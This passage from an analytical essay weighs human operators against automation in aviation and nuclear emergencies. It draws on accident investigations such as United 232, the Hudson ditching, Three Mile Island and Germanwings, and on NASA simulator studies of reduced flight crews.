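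These trials are good evidence that another crew would also have crashed on landing, but weaker evidence about whether another crew would have reached the airport at all, and reaching it gave the survivors their chance. According to AeroSafety World, Reason counted Haynes among the "irreplaceable people" behind great rescues because of how he managed the cockpit and because his early use of the engines kept the aircraft from rolling onto its back. But the NTSB also saw the crew's cooperation as a sign that the teamwork training United had been running for a decade was valuable. If the training mattered that much, other United crews might have done nearly as well.

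The manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration and United had all considered a total loss of hydraulics too unlikely to need a procedure. Yet in 1985 a Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems over Japan. Its crew tried to steer with the engines, the improvisation that later worked at Sioux City, but the plane crashed and more than 500 people died. The two aircraft were damaged differently, so we can't judge from the outcomes which crew flew better.

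People had also helped cause the emergency. The fan burst because of a crack that had grown from a manufacturing defect. United's inspectors had missed the crack 760 flights earlier, when it was probably about half an inch long. A DC-10 without pilots would have failed in the same way if the same inspectors had checked it.

### NASA turns the technique into software

Engineers at NASA and the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas spent the next few years studying whether a computer could do what Haynes's crew had done. Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1996), in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System*, describe beginning with pilots moving the throttles by hand. In a simulator of the MD-11, a three-engined airliner like the DC-10, pilots learned quickly. With practice and a very high workload, they could hold their heading and flight path to within a few degrees,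 but landing on a runway was still very difficult. These results agree with the NTSB about landing, but suggest that practice might help a crew reach the airport.

In the automated version, the pilot selects a direction and an angle of climb or descent with the ordinary autopilot knobs. The computer compares these with the aircraft's actual path and adjusts the thrust of the two wing engines to correct the difference. It also measures how fast the aircraft is pitching, rolling and swinging from side to side, so it can start to damp an oscillation before a person would notice it. When a pilot selected a 2-degree descent, the computer cut the thrust sharply and then began restoring it almost at once. The aircraft reached the new angle in about seven seconds but overshot it by roughly a quarter. The system required only new software in computers the MD-11 already had.

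On 29 August 1995, NASA test pilot Gordon Fullerton used this system to land an MD-11 twice at Edwards Air Force Base in California. On the first landing a safety pilot made one small correction with the normal controls, because the aircraft was sinking too fast 30 feet above the ground. The second landing needed no correction, and the aircraft touched down smoothly on the centreline.

Steering with the knobs was still hard in rough air, and pilots needed three or four approaches before they could line up with the runway consistently. The engineers therefore connected the software to the instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide aircraft to a runway. The MD-11 then landed twice without anyone touching the controls, once within a foot of the centreline. Burcham and colleagues credited the computer's ability to make small changes in thrust as soon as the aircraft began to drift.

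The tests were easier than Sioux City. The hands-off landings took place in nearly ideal weather, and the hydraulics were working on all the landings, so the pilots could set the flaps and trim beforehand. The team did switch off all three hydraulic systems at altitude, and the software kept control, even through a large turn. But the aircraft slowed down, although the simulator had predicted that the loose control surfaces would make it fly faster. It came so close to its minimum speed that the crew turned one hydraulic system back on to adjust the trim before continuing, which Haynes couldn't have done.

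Even so, a computer became better than pilots at a task that the NTSB had considered impossible to teach them. In the removal model, the share of such failures that automation could recover from rose from about zero to a level that may well exceed the crews' share. People who value operators for handling the unforeseen have to allow for this, because engineers can automate the response to a failure once they know about it. Engineers didn't strictly need a rescue to learn from, since the crash in Japan had revealed the same problem. Regulators also ordered changes to the DC-10's hydraulics, which made anyone less likely to need either Haynes's technique or the software.

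### Three and a half minutes over New York

US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009. About two minutes later it flew into a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

| Time | Event |
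|---|---|
| 15:27:19 | The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, turns on the engine ignition, then starts the auxiliary power unit, which drives a spare generator |
| 15:27:23 | He takes over the controls from the first officer |
| 15:27:33 | He reports the emergency and says they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 15:28:05 | The controller offers a runway at LaGuardia; Sullenberger declines and says they may end up in the Hudson |
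| 15:28:46 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 15:29:11 | He tells the passengers to brace |
| 15:29:21 | The controller offers a runway at Teterboro; Sullenberger says they can't do it |
| 15:29:44 | The first officer reports that the engines have not restarted, and Sullenberger asks for the flaps |
| 15:30:43 | The aircraft lands on the river at about 125 knots |

Airbus had written its checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where such failures were most likely, and had not considered a version for low altitude. The aircraft never climbed above about 3,060 feet. One early step called for 300 knots to restart the engines, but after the bird strike the aircraft never exceeded 214. The pilots had no time to begin the second and third parts of the checklist. The first officer had flown the A320 for only 37 hours, but he had just finished training, so he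 knew at once that he needed the paper handbook instead of the instructions on the screen, and where to look in it.

Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit within seconds, without waiting for the checklist, which gave the aircraft a source of electricity that didn't depend on the engines. The A320's pilots steer through computers, which need electricity. In their normal mode, the computers prevent the wing from meeting the air at so steep an angle that it stalls and suddenly loses lift. They were still in that mode at the end of the flight, when Sullenberger pulled the stick back in the last 100 feet and held it fully back for the final two seconds.

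In an older aircraft, pulling back that far could have caused a stall just above the water. The A320's protection removed that risk while Sullenberger had much else to think about. However, the computers also weakened his commands. The angle of attack was 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5, so the aircraft may have hit the water a little harder than necessary. Sullenberger chose the river, but the rescue was partly automated because the computers kept the wing from stalling.

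### Could the aircraft have returned to the airport?

Investigators tested whether the Hudson flight could have reached an airport, using an Airbus simulator that reproduced the weather, weight and flight path. Pilots landed successfully in eight of the 15 usable runs in which they turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust. Five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13 succeeded, two of six at its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro. A further attempt at runway 13 failed after a 35-second delay, which the investigators added to allow for the time a crew would need to understand the failure and decide what to do.

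A single run is weak evidence, but the real flight supports its result. Between 15:27:30 and 15:28:10 the aircraft lost about 1,400 of its 3,060 feet, which it couldn't regain without engine thrust. The simulator pilots also knew exactly what would happen, whereas Sullenberger didn't know that the engines wouldn't recover. More than a minute after the bird strike, he thought the left one was "coming back up a little bit".

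Only a pilot with hindsight could have returned Flight 1549 safely, and even pilots with hindsight failed in nearly half the test runs. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) therefore overstated the results when it described the tests as showing that Sullenberger "could have made it back safely". If a real attempt had failed, the aircraft would probably have crashed in the city. Airbus said that a return to runway 13 was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision. The NTSB, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that ditching offered "the highest probability that the accident would be survivable".

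The eight successes also suggest that a computer might have made some runways reachable, because it could detect the loss of thrust and work out how far the aircraft could glide in much less than 35 seconds. It would still have had to judge whether the engines would recover, and whether the chance of reaching a runway justified the risk to people on the ground.

The decision to land on the river was more exceptional than the landing itself. Pilots in a simulator made 12 usable attempts at the landing, starting 1,500 feet above the river. The aircraft had been certified on the assumption that it would meet the water at an angle of about half a degree. Only one attempt came close to that, by an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. The other 11 ranged from 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, and Sullenberger's angle was 3.4. Many competent pilots could therefore probably have made the landing if they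 had decided on the river in time. The trials also show that the designers had assumed an angle that pilots could seldom achieve, even when prepared for it.

Everyone on board survived, though five people were seriously injured. Seven commuter ferries came to the rescue, the first about three minutes after the landing. Local emergency agencies had turned down the ferry company's request to join their disaster exercises, but the company had run its own drills. The aircraft also carried inflatable slides that doubled as rafts. The NTSB (2010) thought many of the 64 people on the forward slides would probably have been submerged without them.

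### Qantas 32 and the flood of alerts

Qantas 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines broke apart. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pieces went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), states that the crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely back at Singapore.

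Airbus cockpits display the failures the computers detect and the actions the crew should take. This is very helpful after a single fault. But when one event damages many systems, the crew has to work through a long series of instructions while also considering what the faults mean together. An instruction that makes sense for one fault may be unhelpful because of another, and a sensor with damaged wiring may give a false reading.

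US Airways 1549 had a smaller version of the same problem. In the flight's last minute and a half, the system that warns pilots about nearby ground produced 15 alerts, including "too low, gear" and "terrain, terrain, pull up". Neither helped pilots who intended to land on water and had no thrust to climb. These alerts also override a separate warning that the aircraft is losing too much speed. Airbus's ditching checklist had a step for switching the ground alerts off, but the double engine failure checklist, which the crew was using, did not. A machine that followed every alert would have pulled up into a stall. Sullenberger could ignore them because he knew he was trying to land on water, although a designer could also give a computer a ditching mode that ignored them.

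The A380 had unusual expertise in its cockpit. *Qantas Flight 32* (Sullivan, 2010) lists five pilots: the captain, a first officer, a second officer, a captain training to assess other captains, and a senior captain supervising that training. They could share the work in ways that two pilots could not. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since no crew of two faced the same damage.

In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, Reason offered heroic recoveries as evidence for the variability paradox. Qantas 32 fits the paradox less well than United 232. The ATSB praised the Qantas crew for acting "as a competent team in accordance with standard operating procedures", and procedures written for separate failures helped with a combination that nobody had planned for. A computer can follow procedures too, so the human contribution lay mostly in judging how the procedures fitted together,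 which the published praise covers least.

### How the three rescues compare

| | United 232 | US Airways 1549 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Teamwork training, but no procedure for losing all hydraulics | Recent training, but a checklist written for high altitude | Procedures for the separate failures |
| Spare expertise | An off-duty instructor | None | Two extra captains |
| Time | 44 minutes | Under three and a half minutes | Enough to complete the required actions |
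| Luck | The instructor happened to be on board | A river below and ferries nearby | The extra captains happened to be on board |
| Working automation | Almost none that could help with steering | Protection against stalling | Displays of failures and required actions |

Sullenberger and his first officer had no extra expertise to call on and little time, so evidently neither is essential to a rescue. More time did make a different kind of rescue possible on United 232, where the crew could experiment with the throttles and bring in another person to help. Sullenberger had to rely on what he already knew, and when he asked the first officer for ideas near the end, the first officer replied, "actually not".

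The captains' experience may help explain these rescues, but experienced captains also crash, and three successes can't show how much additional flying hours help. Haynes had flown nearly 30,000 hours for United, and Sullenberger had flown almost 20,000 in total.

Preparation and luck are also hard to separate. An instructor was aboard United 232 by luck, but training probably helped make Haynes ready to hand him the throttles. Emergency workers at Sioux City had held a drill a month before the crash, and they called their training a tremendous asset. But the airport didn't normally handle DC-10s, and one that did would have needed more than twice as much firefighting agent.

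### How often crews succeed

These rescues prove that people can sometimes handle failures that designers had ruled out or had not thought through. One clear case is enough to prove this, and it is a fair objection to testing a pilotless aircraft only against a list of known emergencies. The rescues don't show how often people succeed, partly because successful rescues are the ones that become famous.

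A list compiled by Burcham and colleagues gives a rough indication of how often steering with the engines prevents an accident. It covers five types of aircraft whose pilots had resorted to the throttles after major control failures over the previous 20 years. Most of these aircraft crashed, including United 232, and the crashes of just three of the types killed more than 1,200 people. Some of the crews who crashed may still have saved lives.

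To find out whether other crews would have matched Haynes or Sullenberger, researchers would have to give many crews the same failure without warning. The NTSB briefed its pilots before the US Airways trials, so the trials were useful for learning what the aircraft could do but much less so for predicting how a surprised crew would respond.

The crews of all three flights would get no credit under the removal model, because investigators classed the flights as accidents and the model ignores severity. Yet 808 of the 920 people on board survived. Counting deaths would be fairer, but the crews should get credit only for survivors who would have died on an automated aircraft. At Sioux City, that probably means all 184 survivors if the alternative is a 1989 autopilot, which needed hydraulics to steer. With NASA's software, more people might have survived than did with Haynes and his colleagues,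 although NASA never tried the software on an aircraft with that much damage.

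## Cases where operators caused the harm and others or machines stopped it

The crews of United 232 and US Airways 1549 became famous for saving people after a broken engine fan crippled the first aircraft and a flock of geese crippled the second. Other operators have turned a manageable fault into a disaster, and a few have deliberately tried to cause one.

### The cooling water at Three Mile Island

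At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure, as designed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. After two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

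A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny reconstructed what the operators had in front of them.

| Indication | What the operators took it to mean | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light went out | The valve had closed | The control system had sent the signal to close, but the valve was stuck |
| The water level in the pressuriser rose | The system held too much water | Water was escaping through the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere held the level up |
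| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve had been leaking slightly for weeks | Reactor coolant was pouring through it |

No instrument measured the water over the core. Operators inferred it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam controls the reactor's pressure. They had been trained not to let this tank fill up, because without the cushion a surge could damage the pipes. Their training hadn't prepared them for a leak at the top of the tank, which can make the level rise while the pressure falls. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The leak lasted two hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve, and about half of the core melted.

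The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is better evidence that operators are a hazard than any percentage, because the automatic system had responded correctly and people overrode it. But the commission also blamed the training, the control room, the manufacturer and the regulator. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The core survived because they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could have much worse consequences at another plant, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

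Two crews made the same mistake when they met the same fault, which suggests that the mistake came more from their training and instruments than from the individuals. It is still a reason to limit what operators can do, because pumps that nobody could turn down would probably have protected the core in Pennsylvania. The American regulator chose a compromise, requiring instruments that show the valve's real position and rules that keep the pumps running until operators have confirmed that the coolant is safely below its boiling point.

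### The wrong engine on TransAsia 235

TransAsia 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72 with 58 people on board, took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015. According to the final report of Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, a faulty connection in an electronic unit made the right propeller feather, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that they stopped producing thrust. The cockpit display correctly showed that the problem was with the right engine, but within seconds the captain reduced power on the left engine.

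The other pilot asked the captain to wait and cross-check, as the procedure required, but they never did so properly. About 45 seconds after the warning, the crew shut down the left engine. Only seconds before the aircraft hit the Keelung River, the captain realised that he had pulled back the wrong throttle. The crash came two minutes after the warning and killed 43 people.

An ATR 72 can climb on one engine, and the autopilot was flying until the captain disconnected it. Doing nothing for a minute would very probably have been safer than what he did. The airline also had a chance to prevent the accident, because examiners had noted his hesitation over engine failures after take-off and had failed him once before promoting him. A third pilot was observing from the cockpit's spare seat, but nobody interrupted the captain in time.

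But automation started this emergency by feathering the propeller of a working engine. In the removal model, a computer that made the same false diagnosis but then flew on with the other engine would have both caused trouble and recovered from it.

### The locked door on Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings 9525 left the cockpit of his Airbus A320 during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, now alone, lowered the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the autopilot began the descent. He had practised this setting on the outbound flight that morning. The French investigation agency, the BEA, found that he kept the door locked while the captain called, knocked and tried to break it down, and that he did not answer controllers. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft flew into a mountainside in the Alps, killing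 all 150 people on board.

The airline industry had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, but someone inside could block it, so that hijackers couldn't get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code. This feature let the attacker keep his captain out. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the attacker, but neither the airline nor the aviation authorities knew.

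This crash was deliberate, so better instruments would not have prevented it. Many error statistics also exclude such crashes. The count by Shappell and colleagues, for example, left out suicide and other crimes. Those statistics therefore understate the harm pilots cause, but only slightly, because such crashes are very rare. During the period that Holbrook used for his ratio, 2007 to 2016, investigators attributed one other jet airliner crash to a pilot's deliberate act. It happened in Namibia in 2013, when a Mozambican captain locked out his co-pilot and 33 people died. Two crashes in 244 million flights is one in 122 million. The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014, which investigators couldn't explain, may be a third. If an airline removed its pilots solely to prevent such crashes, it would lose the whole benefit if the automation caused more than one additional crash in every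 122 million flights.

### Flydubai 1073

On 30 September 2026, flydubai flight 1073 left Dubai for Tel Aviv with more than 170 people on board, most of them Israelis. Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026) reports that after more than two hours in the air, the plane turned sharply over Saudi Arabia and dived twice. In the steeper dive it lost more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds. The descent tore away the rudder, according to Associated Press' *Why a co-pilot attacked the captain of an Israel-bound flight remains unknown* (2026).

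On 9 October, the Attorney-General of the United Arab Emirates alleged that the 29-year-old co-pilot surprised the captain, Smit Machchhar, and attacked him with the cockpit's emergency axe (Pavithran, 2026, *flydubai incident*). The co-pilot allegedly planned to take over the aircraft and crash it into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. Machchhar fought back and tried to call for help. A captain travelling to fly the return leg was near the cockpit and saw the door opening and closing oddly. He used the access code to enter, saw the attack, and restrained the co-pilot with the help of a flight attendant and several passengers. He and the return flight's co-pilot then regained control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

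Prosecutors say the co-pilot confessed in front of his lawyer and claimed to have acted alone. On 9 October they were still checking that claim and examining the recordings and technical reports. The forensic evidence for an attack is fairly strong, since Machchhar's head injuries matched those an axe would cause and fitted the witnesses' statements. The allegation about the target depends more on the confession, which no court had tested.

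Accounts of the rescue also differ. Associated Press' *FlyDubai co-pilot intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport* (2026) reports that Machchhar opened the door himself, which is also his own account. Both accounts could be partly true if he was struggling with the lock while his colleague entered the code. Prosecutors credit the return crew with regaining control, while a passenger, Yaniv Hayun, said in AsiaOne's *Israel vows to get to 'root' of flydubai attack, UAE launches investigation* (2026) that he had pulled up the control yoke and "straightened the plane out a bit". In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Защита от дурака* (2026), the Russian military pilot Alexander Sinyugin thought that the press had exaggerated a passenger's role and that the Boeing 737's automation had saved everyone. He was guessing, and the aircraft's 16,000-foot fall casts doubt on how well its automatic protection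 worked. The flight recorder should show who or what moved the controls, and when.

The people who hired and cleared the co-pilot may have missed a warning. The Attorney-General's full statement, in Al Bayan's *النائب العام يعلن مستجدات التحقيق في واقعة رحلة "فلاي دبي" رقم (FZ1073)* (2026), says that the co-pilot met flydubai's professional and security requirements and that the checks revealed no extremist views. He had worked for Oman Air until 2024 and briefly for Royal Air Maroc before joining flydubai in January 2026. But IANS's *flydubai co-pilot Hamam Al Hamami was barred from flying in Oman* (2026) relays media reports that he lost permission to fly in Oman in 2024, after he was found with extremist material, and kept only an office job at the airline. If those reports are right, his employment as a pilot was a latent condition, in Reason's sense, that background checks could have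 removed.

Someone who sees operators as a hazard can point out that the only problem on the aircraft was a person with access to the controls. Airline executives admitted that it is hard to guard against such a pilot (Payne and Plucinska, 2026, *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*). Macmillan (2026), in *The Flydubai attack reveals the threat from within that airlines must confront*, argued that safety should not depend on luck or on the bravery of a wounded captain and passengers. Luck certainly played a part, because this flight had a second crew in the cabin and an ordinary flight does not.

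Someone who sees operators as a resource can point to everyone else on board. IANS's *Flydubai aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot* (2026) reports that C.S. Randhawa, president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, credited the additional pilot with the safe landing. WAM's *GCAA commends flydubai Captain Machchhar Smit, crew and passengers after FZ1073 incident* (2026) records the UAE aviation regulator's praise for the captain, crew and passengers. The return crew and a few passengers showed adaptive capacity by working out within minutes how to retake the cockpit, for which no designer had written a procedure.

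Both arguments are sound, but they depend on different comparisons. The rescue shouldn't count in the pilots' favour when the alternative is an aircraft with nobody at the controls, since there would have been no attack to stop. It counts heavily if the alternative is an aircraft with fewer people who can fly it, provided that the person left in the cockpit could still be the attacker. Unions defending the two-pilot rule in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describe the second pilot as the backup, but on this flight the second pilot was the attacker and the person who could act as backup was sitting in the cabin.

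Removing pilots from the aircraft would also still leave some people able to crash it on purpose. Under Uber's plan for pilots in a ground "bunker", an attacker might be able to target several aircraft at once, and passengers could not restrain him.

### Machines that rescue people

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Uber cited, steers F-16 fighters away from the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and keeps calculating whether a recovery would still clear the ground. When almost no margin remains, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Engineers wanted it to act late enough not to interfere with a pilot flying low on purpose.

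In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, had counted 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. Some of these cases are unusually convincing because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive. When a person makes the rescue, it is often unclear what would have happened without them.

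Garmin's Autoland takes over a flight when someone presses a button or when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, broadcasts its intentions, lands and stops the engines. It was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. Early reports said that the pilot had been incapacitated, because the system's synthetic voice had announced it. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, corrected these reports. The system had switched itself on after the cabin lost pressure, but both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They chose to leave it in control because of the weather, the mountains and uncertainty about what else might be wrong.

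The machine landed the aircraft, but the pilots might have landed safely themselves, so we don't know that it saved anyone. It also made a false diagnosis, which did no harm this time. After the flydubai attack, Andrei Patrakov, the founder of a Russian flight-safety service, told a reporter that an autopilot can't fully replace two disabled pilots (Sokolova, 2026, *Автопилот не заменит экипаж, эксперт разобрал инцидент с рейсом Flydubai*). That is still a fair description of an airliner's ordinary autopilot, but the landing qualifies it, because engineers have now built the missing parts for smaller aircraft.

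Neither system would have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, because a pilot can override both. Engineers could remove the override, but then a good pilot couldn't correct the machine when it was wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Crews struggled to counter the software, and it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

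### Counting a machine's saves

Like the famous rescues, these cases can't show how often operators defeat a working safety system, or how often a machine rescues a pilot who can't save himself. Three Mile Island became famous because the operators wrongly cut back the cooling, while an operator who correctly turns off a malfunctioning pump may not even file a report.

Counts of accidents prevented by machines are selective in the same way as counts of those prevented by people. The developers of the F-16 system count the pilots it saves by pulling up in time, while flights on which it acts too late or not at all go into the accident records. The count may include pilots who would have recovered on their own a second later, and the company that keeps it also sells the aircraft. Machine records can be more complete than human ones, because computers can log every activation, including unnecessary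 ones, while people rarely report their routine corrections. But a log of activations leaves out dangers that the machine failed to recognise.

Before the system arrived, flying into the ground had caused about a quarter of the F-16 fleet's aircraft losses and three-quarters of its pilot deaths. A better measure of the system is the rate of those crashes per flying hour before and after 2014. This would include the system's failures as well as its successes, although changes in training and missions could also affect it. Autoland's record is much too short for this comparison, because a system that failed in half of all emergencies would still have had an even chance of landing safely in its first.

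## Simulator experiments and accident records on smaller flight crews

Researchers can use a simulator to test how an airliner crew handles failures with one pilot removed, which they cannot do on a real flight. They can also record every attempt, including those that go badly.

### The NASA and FAA experiment

NASA's Langley Research Center and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recruited 36 pilots from five American airlines and paired each captain with a first officer from the same company. Over two days, the 18 crews flew between Denver and Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator of the kind airlines use for training. They brought their own airlines' checklists, and a live controller answered their radio calls. The researchers simulated six failures: a hydraulic leak, the loss of both generators, a broken generator drive shaft, unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak and a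 runaway rudder trim.

For each of the hydraulic and electrical failures, six runs had both pilots at the controls, six had one pilot alone, and six had a "reduced crew". In the reduced crews, the first officer flew while the captain rested, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and the captain could return only after a two-minute delay. The researchers timed how long pilots took to start the right checklist and noted missed steps, choices of airport and the quality of the landing. Pilots also rated their workload from 0 to 100 and the safety of the flight from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).

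The hydraulic leak disabled one of the aircraft's two main hydraulic systems and disconnected the autopilot that depended on it. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that two-pilot crews started the right checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, while the smaller crews took about three times as long. The imposed delay explains most of the extra time for the reduced crews. The single pilots were slow because they had to fly by hand while looking for the checklist.

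Two of the six single pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. The other was so busy with the checklist that he barely attended to the flying for nearly ten minutes, while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. By luck, a controller had already cleared him to descend. In one reduced crew, the returning captain assumed the first officer had finished the first part of the checklist, so they left an overheating pump switched on. All 18 runs still ended in a safe landing at Albuquerque.

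*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Collins and colleagues, 2017) covered the false airspeed readings. In both that failure and the hydraulic leak, reduced crews took about two minutes longer than two-pilot crews, roughly the delay the researchers had imposed.

Losing both generators was much harder to handle. Pilots lost the autopilot, automatic throttle and weather radar, and only the left-hand pilot still had working flight displays, powered by a battery guaranteed for 30 minutes. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* that all six pilots flying alone quickly decided to return to Denver, which had thunderstorms and low cloud, without looking for better weather nearby. Half of the two-pilot crews found Grand Junction, where the cloud base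 was at 10,000 feet. One reduced crew chose Santa Fe and took 48 minutes to land, well beyond the battery's guaranteed life.

The broken drive shaft left the 737 with one generator and a confusing set of warning lights. The most important checklist was the one for disconnecting the damaged drive, which could otherwise have started an engine fire. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, reports that one pilot flying alone was too busy to run any checklist. The table gives the number of runs, out of six, in which each event occurred.

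| Failure and result | Two pilots | Reduced crew | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive shaft: ran the right checklist first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive shaft: ran it at some point before landing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Drive shaft: cabin lost pressure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Generators: asked about better weather | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Generators: diverted to Grand Junction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Generators: left the side of the runway | 0 | 1 | 1 |
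| Generators: landed hard enough to collapse tyres | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Two-pilot crews did at least as well as the other crews on every row, but with six runs per group, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. Four of the six two-pilot crews ran the drive shaft checklist before landing, compared with four of the other 12. If crew size made no difference, a gap at least that large in the two-pilot crews' favour would still appear about one time in five. The Grand Junction result would appear by chance only about one time in 40, but it is one of many results the researchers could have picked out.

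The reduced crews' landings are harder to explain. By the time they approached the runway after the generator failure, the two pilots had been working together for over 20 minutes, so they should have flown about as well as the full crews. Etherington and colleagues could not explain why they flew worse.

A second pilot didn't help keep the cabin pressurized after the generator failure. The cabin lost pressure in every run except one, in which the pilot was flying alone. No crew understood how to restore the pressure. The simulator may partly explain this, since pilots said their ears would have warned them earlier in a real aircraft.

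### What the experiment can show about pilots

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises NASA's overall paper on the six failures. Crews of every size made errors, but single pilots made more than reduced crews and had a significantly higher workload. Every run ended in a landing that NASA called safe, though that description is generous for the runs with collapsed tyres and for the one in which a single pilot forgot the flaps, landed at 200 knots and left the runway before steering back onto it.

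The crash-free record also covers few emergencies, only 36 if pilots flying alone faced each of the six failures six times. Even if they crashed in 8 percent of such emergencies, they would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 36 without a crash. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a second pilot makes flying less error-prone, but it can't show how many accidents the second pilot prevents.

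The NASA and FAA experiment compared two pilots with one and never tested an empty cockpit, so it provides even less evidence about the first pilot. The removal model depends on the gap between the share of problems that operators recover from and the share that automation would recover from alone. Someone could accept all the NASA and FAA results and still think that a well-designed computer would do better than one or two pilots.

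We can infer part of the missing comparison from the aircraft's design. After the generator failure, the 737 had no working autopilot, so it would almost certainly have crashed without a pilot. After the hydraulic leak, a second autopilot was still available, and somebody only had to switch it on. The pilot was essential in both cases on today's 737, but with a simple change, the software could have switched on the second autopilot after the leak.

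The aircraft and the pilots' training probably made the second pilot look more valuable than in an aircraft designed for one pilot. The 737-800 lacks the interactive electronic checklists and system diagrams found in newer airliners, and the single pilots had no special training in flying alone. But the hydraulic and drive shaft failures came near the end of a flight whose route was already in the computer, which made them easier to handle alone. The pilots also knew the purpose of the experiment, so they were probably less surprised than a crew on an ordinary flight would be. The failures were probably much more severe than the malfunctions that observers record on 20 percent of normal flights.

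In the worst emergencies, even two pilots may be too few. Sarter and colleagues found that extra pilots who happened to be on board helped in half of the 14 rescues they studied. To estimate how much an extra pilot improves the odds of a rescue, researchers would also need to know how often one was on board when a crew failed.

### One pilot in cruise while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider a smaller change. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would sleep for two hours or more while the other flew alone. The aim is to use fewer pilots on long flights. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to find out whether this arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout.

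*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers a review of earlier studies, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, concerned fatigue, boredom and waking up. In the other, pilots in an A350 simulator handled normal flights and failures. Rutten, Zon and Roelen warn that the A320 experiment had few participants and advise caution with its results.

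Rutten and colleagues were most concerned about a pilot who falls ill or becomes impaired while alone. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacity, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. They found no monitoring equipment as effective as a second pilot, who can see that someone is sweating or making illogical inputs and can ask what is wrong. Cameras that track eyelids may not work well when the pilot wears sunglasses, and software that looks for odd inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. A flight attendant could check every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would still wait seven and a half minutes on average to be found, and many cargo flights have no flight attendants.

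Fatigue makes this problem more likely. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots can also get tired when flying with a colleague, and a scheme that lets them sleep more might help, but the researchers could not tell whether it would leave pilots better rested overall.

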